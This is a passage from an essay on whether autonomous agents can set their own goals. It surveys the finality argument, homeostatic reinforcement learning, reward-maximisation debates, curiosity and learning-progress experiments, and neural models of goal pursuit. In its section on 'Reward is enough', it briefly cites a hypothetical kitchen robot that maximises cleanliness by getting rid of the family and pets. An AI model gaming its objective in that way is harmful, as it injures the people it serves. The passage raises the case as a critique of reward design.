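Totschnig's second objection is that a goal gets its authority from a higher value. An agent with a general understanding of the world would know this, and would adopt only goals that its values supported. He considers this argument incontrovertible, but it assumes that an agent will drop a goal it can't justify. People can learn why evolution made them crave sugar and go on craving it. An intelligent machine might likewise understand what a justification is without needing one to act.

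The computer scientist Louise Dennis gives a simpler reply to the finality argument in *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* (2020). No agent has a perfect model of the world, so an agent that would never knowingly change its goal might still do so by accident. For example, a man who takes a job only for the money may come to care more about the work. So final goals can change, but a goal that changes by accident is hardly one the agent has set.

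### Internal, changeable and independent

A goal may be an agent's own because it is inside the agent, because the agent can change it, or because it is subject to no higher standard. A goal can have one of these properties without the others. If a manufacturer sealed a thermostat's dial inside the case, the reference value would be internal and users could not change it, but the thermostat would be no more autonomous than before.

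In *How (Not) to Model Autonomous Behaviour*, Di Paolo and Iizuka (2007) used simulated evolution to produce agents that could catch falling circles and avoid diamonds, or the reverse, depending on an external signal. The best agents succeeded more than 85% of the time. Di Paolo and Iizuka then replaced the signal with a small circuit inside one agent. The circuit's output depended on its own rhythm and on what the agent saw, so the agent switched between catching circles and catching diamonds without outside instructions.

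Di Paolo and Iizuka deny that this made the agent autonomous. The circuit could just as well have controlled the agent remotely from another room, and they argue that placing the source of control inside a system does not make the system autonomous. The remote-control test is too strict, because in principle a person's hypothalamus could also work from another room. A better reason to doubt the agent's autonomy is that the results of its choices never changed how the circuit made them.

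They consider another model more promising, though still not fully autonomous. In it, an agent had to approach one of two lights while keeping its internal activity within one of two ranges. If the activity left both ranges, the connections between the agent's artificial neurons changed until the activity returned to one of them. The agent could therefore prefer one light for some time and later switch to the other. Both its internal activity and its surroundings affected when it switched.

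Babcock and McShea argue in *Agency as Internal Control* that guidance comes from inside to varying degrees. They compare a swimmer caught in a current with one who swims out to escape noisy children. Both move away from the shore, but the second swimmer's own wants direct the movement. Even an animal with an internal goal may need outside guidance to reach it. A dung beetle rolls its ball straight away from the dung pile using polarised light from the sky, and gets lost if experimenters block its view overhead.

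Having goals that can change isn't enough to make a system autonomous. A thermostat with a timer changes its target temperature every night, but someone else chose the schedule. A drug could change a person's goals without making her any more autonomous.

Complete independence from higher standards is rarer still. Yin's animals serve their essential variables, and Barandiaran and Rama's agents maintain their webs of habits. Totschnig's agents follow values, which he says might come from the objective world, reason, evolution or the agent's own will. An agent doesn't decide what the first three require. Dennis points out that an agent couldn't change some of these values once it had acquired them, so even a fully autonomous agent might have permanent limits. If premise 4 is true, such an agent can't be autonomous, because all its goals would serve standards it didn't set and can't change.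 Totschnig can't accept that premise without excluding some of his own examples.

### Hungry, then thirsty

A simple model shows how much an agent's goals can change while its target stays fixed. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) defines an animal's drive as its distance from a state in which its bodily needs are met, and the reward for an action as the amount by which the action reduces that drive. This definition of reward explains where reward comes from, which standard theories of reinforcement learning leave open.

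In a simplified version with only two needs,

drive = hunger² + thirst²

Suppose hunger is 4 and thirst is 3, so the drive is 4² + 3² = 25. Eating lowers hunger by 2 and drinking lowers thirst by 2. At each step, the animal does whatever brings the larger reward.

| Hunger | Thirst | Drive | Reward for eating | Reward for drinking | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 25 | 12 | 8 | Eat |
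| 2 | 3 | 13 | 4 | 8 | Drink |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 0 | Eat |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | −4 | 0 | Neither |

The animal pursues food, then water, then food again. Its goals are internal and change without outside instruction, but the function never changes.

Eating then drinking brings the same total reward, 20, as drinking then eating. The order matters only if later rewards count for less. With a discount factor of 0.9, eating first is worth 12 + 0.9 × 8 = 19.2, and drinking first is worth 8 + 0.9 × 12 = 18.8. Keramati and Gutkin proved that, with discounting, the behaviour that brings the most reward also minimises the total discounted drive. In this model, maximising reward and controlling the body's condition are therefore the same task.

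One objection is that the animal changed only its subgoals. Totschnig makes this point about software agents that supposedly set their own agenda, even though their designers have already given them an order of preference. Similarly, a self-driving car can switch from turning left to turning right without changing its destination.

Learning makes the subgoals much more varied, but it doesn't remove the objection. In one experiment that Keramati and Gutkin model, animals were given a distinctive cue before a daily injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days the fall in temperature gradually disappeared, and when the cue came without the injection, the animals' temperature rose above normal. They had learned to warm themselves in advance, which still served the old goal of keeping a normal temperature. Flexible, learned behaviour is therefore weak evidence against a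 fixed target.

Dennis considers a machine that makes paper clips only because this serves humanity, and turns to something else once there are enough. She doubts that having a fixed highest goal must make such a machine autonomous only in the weak sense. Her case is stronger if that goal leaves a lot undecided. In the last row of the table, neither eating nor drinking would lower the animal's drive. If the function covers only hunger and thirst, and other activities don't affect these, it gives the same score to sleeping, playing and exploring. The target limits what the animal can do next but doesn't dictate it, so premise 3 is false of this animal.

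Di Paolo and Iizuka think such open moments are common in everyday life. A man puts down the page he is reading, hears a car horn, looks out of the window, notices the state of his garden and decides to work on it. The horn affected what he did only because he had no pressing task. By contrast, robots that engineers evolve to reach a target tend to hover around it.

A defender of fixed targets could add curiosity or boredom to the function so that the garden scored higher than the page, but would need independent evidence for adding it.

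### Would goals without a standard be arbitrary?

If the animal could replace its drive function, it would choose the new one either by some standard, which would then be its highest, or arbitrarily. Defenders of the finality argument similarly hold that an agent without a well-defined goal would either do nothing or act arbitrarily. Di Paolo and Iizuka's agent behaved in much this arbitrary way, switching between circles and diamonds for no reason of its own.

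This is a strong objection to the idea that autonomous goals must answer to no standard, but it doesn't show that one particular standard must stay fixed. A woman might leave politics because she values her family, and later ask her family to share the housework because she values fairness. After some years of arguing about fairness, she might decide that generosity matters more. She has a reason for each change, and she can criticise each value in light of the others. Barandiaran and Rama allow for something like this when they describe goals as a network rather than a strict ranking, although they still put self-maintenance at the top.

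An observer could look back over a person's whole life and write a function that fits it, but that function would not have dictated what she did. The argument against fixed targets therefore applies only to targets that help produce behaviour.

Horibe and Suzuki make a similar objection to models like Keramati and Gutkin's. These models replace external rewards with internal variables, but the researcher still defines what the animal maximises. Keramati and Gutkin can reply that the hypothalamus, which monitors bodily needs, communicates with the brain's reward-learning circuits. This link makes their model a plausible account of the mechanism for food and water, but it isn't evidence that the same function governs how people choose careers or political causes.

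### Is reward enough?

In *Reward is enough* (2021), David Silver and colleagues argue that maximising reward is enough to produce intelligence. If they are right, a single fixed target could produce every intelligent ability. Their example is a kitchen robot that maximises cleanliness. To do this well, it would need to recognise dirty utensils, handle them, remember where they are, and understand conversation well enough to predict the next mess. It would also need the social skill to persuade children to be tidier.

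Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, objects that the robot could also maximise cleanliness by getting rid of the utensils, the pets and the family. To prevent this, a person would have to add constraints and revise them whenever the household gained a young child or a pet. This is a good objection to using cleanliness as the reward, but it doesn't show that the robot would lack intelligence, since getting rid of all these might take a great deal of it. The example better supports the claim that the robot isn't autonomous in the strong sense, because someone else has to decide what its goals should be.

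Glukhov also considers entrepreneurs, who can typically expect little reward for innovating, or even a small loss, because most of the benefits go to other people. A theorist could count a sense of calling as part of the reward, but Glukhov argues that it would then be impossible to say exactly what entrepreneurs maximise or how they know they are maximising it.

A more precise criticism concerns the reward hypothesis, the idea that maximising a single reward can express every goal. Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, explain that researchers have identified five axioms under which the hypothesis holds, but that some preferences violate them, for example when people can't compare their options.

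Suppose someone thinks that neither law nor music would be the better career for her. If she thought them exactly equal, a slightly higher salary in law would make her prefer law. If the extra money leaves her as undecided as before, no pair of numbers can represent her view, because unequal numbers would have ranked one career above the other from the start. Such cases suggest how someone could set a goal that her reasons don't dictate without acting arbitrarily, since she has good reasons for either career. But she might just be unsure which is better, and it is hard to distinguish that uncertainty from the careers being truly incomparable.

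Hamidi and Deacon say that even if a single reward could express every goal, we would still need to know where an agent's reward comes from. Engineers ultimately supply it in artificial systems, while researchers usually attribute it to evolution in animals. Hamidi and Deacon suggest that something like natural selection might also happen among patterns of activity in a brain, so that new reward functions could emerge within a lifetime. That would contradict the claim that the brain's target is fixed, but they acknowledge that the mechanism is hypothetical.

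### Is agency useful in biology?

Some theorists think that all organisms, even those without a nervous system, have a basic form of agency. In *Biological agency: a concept without a research program*, DiFrisco and Gawne (2025) criticise attempts to make this idea important in evolutionary biology. They define biological agency as the capacity for goal-directed, self-determining activity. They say that some proponents claim neither natural selection nor physiological and developmental mechanisms can explain this capacity. They conclude that the idea is theoretically unsound and that current biology doesn't support it.

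In *A response to ‘Biological agency’*, Philip Ball objects that the target of that paper is too broad, although he agrees that such bold claims would need strong evidence. In Quanta Magazine's *Is life just different* (2026), DiFrisco says that agency is a psychological concept traditionally used for human behaviour, and that extending it to all life risks implying a hidden self-awareness.

The criticism is weaker against the autonomy argument than against the broader claims about evolution. Horibe and Suzuki, for example, deny that agency requires any forces beyond ordinary physics. But the autonomy argument also needs to produce results. Barandiaran and Rama use their theory to analyse a mistake in which babies who have repeatedly found a toy in one place look for it there again after watching someone hide it elsewhere. This reinterprets a familiar finding. A prediction that control theory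 or reinforcement learning doesn't make would be better evidence.

Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, propose a more modest use of the idea. Their test is whether something could maintain itself and reproduce if moved elsewhere in its normal environment. A free-living cell, most whole organisms and a honeybee colony usually could, which makes them candidates for having goals. A single human gene could not, nor could most organs unless a surgeon reconnected them. Passing the test doesn't prove that something has goals. Bourrat and Barron also warn that explanations in terms of goals, though often shorter, can omit important details of the mechanism.

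By this test, the candidate is the whole animal, not its brain, which would quickly die if someone moved it elsewhere in the body without reconnecting it. So finding a circuit that optimised a fixed function wouldn't be enough to show that the animal was bound to that function. Researchers would also need to show that the circuit controls the animal's other goals and that nothing else in the animal can overrule it.

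## How people and animals come to have goals

In most experiments on learning, the experimenter decides what counts as success, so the results show how people pursue goals but not how they come to have them. Researchers also disagree about what a goal is. *What's the Goal?* lists competing definitions, including a desired state, a reward function and something like a habit. *A goal-centric outlook on learning* (Molinaro and Collins, 2023) defines a goal broadly as a representation of a future state that an agent is motivated to bring about.

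They argue that a goal affects what people notice, which actions they consider and what they find rewarding. For example, two skiers might start at the top of the same slope, one racing in a slalom and the other looking for her friends. The racer watches the gates, considers only routes that pass them correctly and is pleased with a fast time. The other skier can ignore the gates, and a fast run doesn't help her if it doesn't lead to her friends.

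### When a picture becomes a reward

Food is rewarding without any training, and money becomes rewarding because it buys other things. McDougle and colleagues asked whether an image with no such history could also act as a reward if people made it their goal. *Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning* (Molinaro and Collins, 2026) reports a close replication and several new experiments.

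Participants had to learn which of three keys went with each of six pictures. In some blocks, a correct press earned a point. In others, each trial began with two abstract images, one labelled "goal" and the other "nongoal", and a correct press made the goal image appear. People could learn the keys this way even when the images changed on every trial, though not as well as from points. Earlier work found that such learning engages reward circuits beneath the cortex.

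The difficulty seems to be keeping the goal in mind. In an experiment with 54 people, participants learned worse the more goal images a block contained, from one to four, although only one mattered on any trial. They recognised the goal images as reliably as points, so they weren't simply missing their rewards. In another experiment, with 51 people and eight shapes in each block, participants learned better when a simple rule, such as "all the filled shapes", identified the goals than when they had to combine shape, colour and filling. Molinaro and Collins conclude that people first hold goals in working memory, which leaves less of it for learning, and later replace them with a simpler rule if they can find one.

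These results are hard to explain with a fixed list of rewarding things, but a fixed rule that takes the current goal as an input, such as "1 if the outcome matches the goal, 0 if it doesn't", can easily explain them. Also, the participants were students earning course credit, and they accepted the goals the experimenter gave them.

A rule like this can't explain why someone chooses a goal. If goals determine what is valuable, the agent needs some other value to choose between goals. Molinaro and Collins acknowledge this circularity in their review, and suggest that it may help to explain habits and addiction, because reaching a goal is rewarding and so makes the agent more likely to choose it again. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025) proposes that agents choose the most detailed goals that their resources allow them to control. A beginner at darts might aim for the board, and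 an expert for one narrow ring. This would avoid the circularity, but the player wouldn't have chosen the standard by which she picks her goals.

### Value as progress

The natural world does not award points as video games do, so an animal's brain has to determine what a sensation, such as the taste of an apple, is worth. In *Where does value come from?* (2019), Juechems and Summerfield call this problem the reward paradox and propose that value is progress towards states that the agent has set internally. Keramati and Gutkin had defined reward for hunger and thirst as the fall in distance from a desired state, and this proposal extends their rule to other goals.

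Suppose a wrestler who weighs 72 kilograms loses one. If he wants to weigh 70, his distance from the goal falls from 2 to 1, and the reward is 1. If he wants to weigh 75, the distance rises from 3 to 4, and the same loss brings a reward of −1.

This idea combines control with reward learning. The desired weight is a reference value, and the difference between it and the actual weight is the error. In a simple control loop, the error drives the action directly, which works only if the system already has a suitable response. Here, a fall in the error also acts as a reward, so the system can learn by reinforcement which actions reduce the error. Juechems and Summerfield think people form new reference values as they learn, for things like financial stability, moral worth and professional status.

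There is evidence that taxi drivers tend to stop work once they have earned a certain amount, even when customers are plentiful. Suppose a driver stops at $200. He works 5 hours on a good day, at $40 an hour, and 10 hours on a bad day, at $20 an hour, earning $400 in 15 hours. If he worked 7.5 hours on each day, he would earn $450 in the same time. A reference value for daily income explains this behaviour better than a wish to earn as much as possible per hour.

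In *A Network for Computing Value Equilibrium in the Human Medial Prefrontal Cortex*, Juechems, Balaguer and colleagues tested the idea with people in a brain scanner. The participants stocked a virtual zoo with lions and elephants, and their pay depended on whichever animal they had fewer of. Someone with two lions and six elephants would therefore earn more by adding one lion than by adding three elephants. People's choices depended on both which animal they lacked and how many of each were on offer. Activity in one part of the medial prefrontal cortex, near the front of the brain, varied with how far a choice restored the balance, and activity in another part varied with the imbalance itself. But the researchers paid people to keep the numbers balanced, so someone who wanted only money would also have tried to balance them.

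Bodily needs don't explain all behaviour. Hungry animals will drink water sweetened with saccharine, which contains no nutrition, and animals keep eating after experimenters have put food directly into their stomachs. Juechems and Summerfield accept that liking alone drives some actions.

Rats also don't automatically turn a new need into a new goal. *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward* describes hungry rats that learned to earn food pellets with one action and sugar solution with another. When experimenters made them thirsty instead, the rats worked harder for the solution only if they had first drunk it while thirsty. So a rat must learn how a drink affects its thirst before being thirsty makes it work harder for that drink. Juechems and Summerfield's theory allows for this because it assumes that animals learn how outcomes affect their internal states.

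A bigger problem is explaining how people set the desired states. If people could freely choose these states to reduce the distance from their current ones, they should want whatever they already have. The wrestler could be perfectly satisfied by making 72 kilograms the target weight. Juechems and Summerfield say that the ultimate aim is balance among all of a person's goals, but this wouldn't stop people from setting every goal to match what they already have. *Subjective functions* (2025) proposes that agents generate objectives from the prediction errors they expect, a rule meant to resist such self-deception. Future experiments could test whether this rule predicts the goals that people choose.

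### Inventing games

People often give themselves goals that meet no obvious need. Gareth Wild, for example, set out to park in every space of a supermarket car park. To study goals like this, Davidson, Todd and colleagues asked people to explore a simulation of a child's bedroom and invent a single-player game (*Goals as Reward-Producing Programs*, 2024).

Researchers collected 98 games that people had invented and translated each into a short program that takes a record of what a player did and returns a score. For a throwing game, the program might check that the player picked up a ball, threw it and got it into the bin, in that order, and then add a point. The programs used 126 kinds of component. Five common kinds made up almost half of all the components used, but half of the kinds appeared only once. One unusual game required throwing a toy block from the rug onto the desk without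 leaving the rug or breaking anything. People also used common sense about objects when inventing games. A few games involved throwing blocks, but none required stacking balls.

Davidson and colleagues then built a model that invents games. It scores how human-like a game is, using a weighted sum of 89 features. The model learned the weights by comparing people's games with scrambled versions. To invent games, it makes random changes to existing ones and keeps a new game if it is the first of its type or scores higher than the current game of that type.

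A hundred people rated the games on seven qualities, including fun and creativity. The ratings did not differ significantly between people's games and the model's games of the same types. The model's games of types that no participant had invented were rated lower, partly because their elements didn't always fit together.

The model produced 2,000 different games by applying one scoring rule to many types of game, so a large supply of new goals is weak evidence against a fixed higher-level objective. But the model learned its rule from games that people had already invented, so it doesn't explain why anyone would want to play them. Inventing a game at a researcher's request is also different from adopting it as a goal.

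### Choosing what to learn

In *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021) let 382 people choose which of four tasks to practise. In each task, people guessed which food the members of a family of cartoon monsters liked. In the easiest family, one visible feature, such as the size of a monster's flame, determined the answer. The second family added an irrelevant feature, and in the third the answer depended on two features together. In the fourth, the computer picked the answers at random, so nobody could learn them.

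After practising on every family, people made 250 guesses, choosing a family each time. Those who expected a test made 37% of their guesses on the random family, while those who could do as they liked made 23% on it and 33% on the easiest one. Nearly two-thirds of the second group mastered more than one family, even though they had no test to prepare for.

Ten and colleagues modelled the attraction of each family as

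attraction = a × success rate + b × learning progress

The success rate covers the last 15 guesses for that family. Learning progress is the success rate in the later part of those guesses minus the rate in the earlier part. Suppose a woman has improved from 50% to 80% on the third family, always gets the easiest right, and has stayed at 50% on the random one. If she chooses the family with the lowest success rate, she will pick the random one and learn nothing. Following her learning progress will instead lead her to the third family, and she will lose interest once she has mastered it.

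For more than 70% of people, the model with both terms fitted better than models with only one. Among those whose choices depended mainly on progress, 64% mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35% of those who mainly sought low success rates.

This is good evidence that people keep track of their progress, but not that everyone seeks it. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average weight on progress was below 0.1 in both groups, and individual weights varied widely around that average. Many people must therefore have tended to leave families on which they were improving.

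Other experiments have found a more consistent effect of learning progress. In *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, Poli, Meyer and colleagues found that people were more likely to stay with a sequence of events while they were learning more from it. Their 2024 paper, *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty*, found a similar preference among 102 children playing a hiding game.

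Researchers still disagree about how to measure learning progress. In *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024) argue for using the size of a change regardless of its direction, and call for experiments to distinguish between the possible measures. With any of these measures, a fixed formula could keep leading a person to new tasks, because a task stops being attractive once the person has mastered it.

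In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) found that people gradually explored the available goals and differed in how they did so. These differences don't count against the idea that people have fixed objectives, since each person could have a different one.

### Variety without external reward

Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, start from the fact that animals move and play even when nothing rewards them. Their maximum occupancy principle holds that an agent tries to keep its future actions and situations as varied as possible. Starting from its present state, it maximises the average total, over all future steps t, of

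γᵗ × [α × H(action) + β × H(next state)]

H is uncertainty, measured in bits as in Shannon's theory. Here it is applied to what the agent will do and to what will happen next. The weights α and β set how much each uncertainty counts, and γ is the discount factor.

Let α be 1, β be 0 and γ be 0.9. An agent that chooses equally among four actions gains 2 bits at each step, and an agent with only one possible action gains nothing. A dead agent has no choices, so it gains nothing more. Suppose an agent has enough energy for five more steps. If it wanders freely and then dies, its total is about 8.2 bits. If it spends three steps going straight to a food supply that will never run out, it gains nothing on the way but 2 bits at every later step, for a total of about 14.6. The agent therefore goes to the food, even though the formula gives food no value.

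In one simulation, an agent that maximised the variety of its behaviour lived in four rooms with food in the corners. It explored all four rooms, and went directly to food when its energy was low. An agent rewarded for food stayed near one source most of the time, and one that moved at random soon starved. In another simulation, a mouse had to lure a cat away from the food by running around an obstacle. The mouse that maximised variety ran clockwise about as often as anticlockwise. A mouse rewarded for staying alive ran clockwise up to 90% of the time, even though Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues had added enough random moves to match the first mouse's average lifespan.

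The researchers say they abandon reward maximisation, but they abandon only rewards that come from outside the agent's own pattern of behaviour. The agent still maximises a fixed quantity, which *Intrinsic Motivation as Constrained Entropy Maximization* writes as a reward function. The researchers also choose the available actions, what counts as death, and the values of α, β and γ. When the agent goes to find food, it is serving a target it can't change.

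The principle predicts that an agent that maximises occupancy should keep varying its behaviour, even in a familiar environment with fixed rewards. A pure reward maximiser should eventually stop, because such an environment always has a best strategy that involves no randomness. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues point out that well-trained mice still make occasional random choices in simple tasks, but these could be mistakes, or checks on whether the task has changed. Birdsong is better evidence. Adult male birds vary their songs more when alone than when courting, and a particular brain circuit controls this variability, so it isn't just unavoidable noise. But the birds might be practising, which a reward maximiser with more to learn would also do.

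### How a brain might hold a goal

An animal with several possible goals must choose one and pursue it long enough to succeed. In *Unraveling the Mysteries of Motivation*, the neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly divides a goal into three parts, each of which depends mainly on a different area at the front of the brain. The orbitofrontal cortex keeps track of the desired outcome, such as water or company. The dorsolateral prefrontal cortex holds the plan for getting it, and the anterior cingulate cortex weighs the outcome against the effort and other drawbacks.

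In O'Reilly's account, these areas influence one another until they settle on a combination that fits together. The basal ganglia then approve this plan with a "Go" signal or reject it with a "NoGo" signal, depending on what they have learned through dopamine. After a rejection, the process starts again with another plan. Considering one plan at a time prevents confusion, because a signal meaning "too much effort" can then refer only to that plan.

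O'Reilly and colleagues built a simulated rat that works this way. On each run it has two needs, such as thirst and a lack of vitamins, and it can find meat, water, sugar or vegetables in four places. Some of the food is bitter or rotten. The rat settles on the target that best satisfies its needs and holds that goal while it approaches.

O'Reilly thinks that people value things differently when choosing a goal and when pursuing it. Someone may put off writing a report for days, then find that it isn't so bad once she has started. Experiments provide evidence that people become committed to their goals. Molinaro and Collins describe a study in which people set out for one of two equally distant targets. When a disruption left them closer to the other target, they usually kept to their original choice. In the card game described in *Building momentum*, people tended to favour the set on which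 they had made the most progress over the one they could currently add to fastest. Commitment can be sensible, since a nearly complete set needs fewer cards to finish.

The three areas are less specialised than O'Reilly's account implies. Single neurons in all three respond to outcomes, plans and the downsides of actions, and the areas differ more clearly in the combined activity of many neurons. But damage to the orbitofrontal cortex does make it harder to adapt when an outcome changes in value, as the account predicts.

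O'Reilly holds that biological needs ultimately drive all goals, but says nobody yet knows how people learn entirely new ones. The abstract images are a difficult case because no biological need favours one of them over another. A participant might want the goal image because she needs to feel competent or to please other people, but researchers would have to find evidence of that need outside the experiment.

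### Could one objective choose all these goals?

A fixed higher-level objective could produce each of these results, but it would be a different objective each time. People might pursue an abstract image because they want to do what the experimenter asked, and choose a task because they want to learn. They might stop driving a taxi to keep work and rest in balance, and invent a game to avoid boredom. Anyone who claims that a single objective governs a person has to combine these four in one function, and then use that function to predict what the person will choose in a new situation.

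A variation on the experiment with the monsters could test this. On average, people who could do as they liked preferred families with high success rates, while people who expected a test preferred families with low ones. So the preference for easy or hard tasks can't be the fixed objective. A defender of the fixed objective could say that both groups wanted to do well and the test changed what this required. If so, people should return to easier families soon after the experimenter cancels the test. If they kept choosing hard ones, they might have adopted challenge as a goal in itself, or they might just have formed a habit. To tell which, the experimenter could remove the hard families and see whether people looked for difficulty elsewhere.

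The abstract images could provide an even clearer test. When Molinaro and Collins kept the same goal images throughout an experiment, people who were at first indifferent to the images came to prefer them to the nongoal images. An experimenter could then announce that the images no longer meant anything, and deduct points for seeing them. People whose only objective was to earn points should stop choosing the images at once. If some people gave up points to see them, and found a new way to do so when the old one stopped working, the images would have become goals in their own right.

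A fixed learning rule might still have caused this change, for example by making people like whatever has often accompanied success. But a goal doesn't have to serve the rule that produced it. According to the autonomy argument, an agent bound to a fixed target adopts other goals only because they serve that target. Someone who gave up points to see a meaningless image would not be serving the target of earning points. A defender of the fixed-target view could reply that the person's true target had always included seeing such images, but would then have to explain why the person was indifferent to them at the start.
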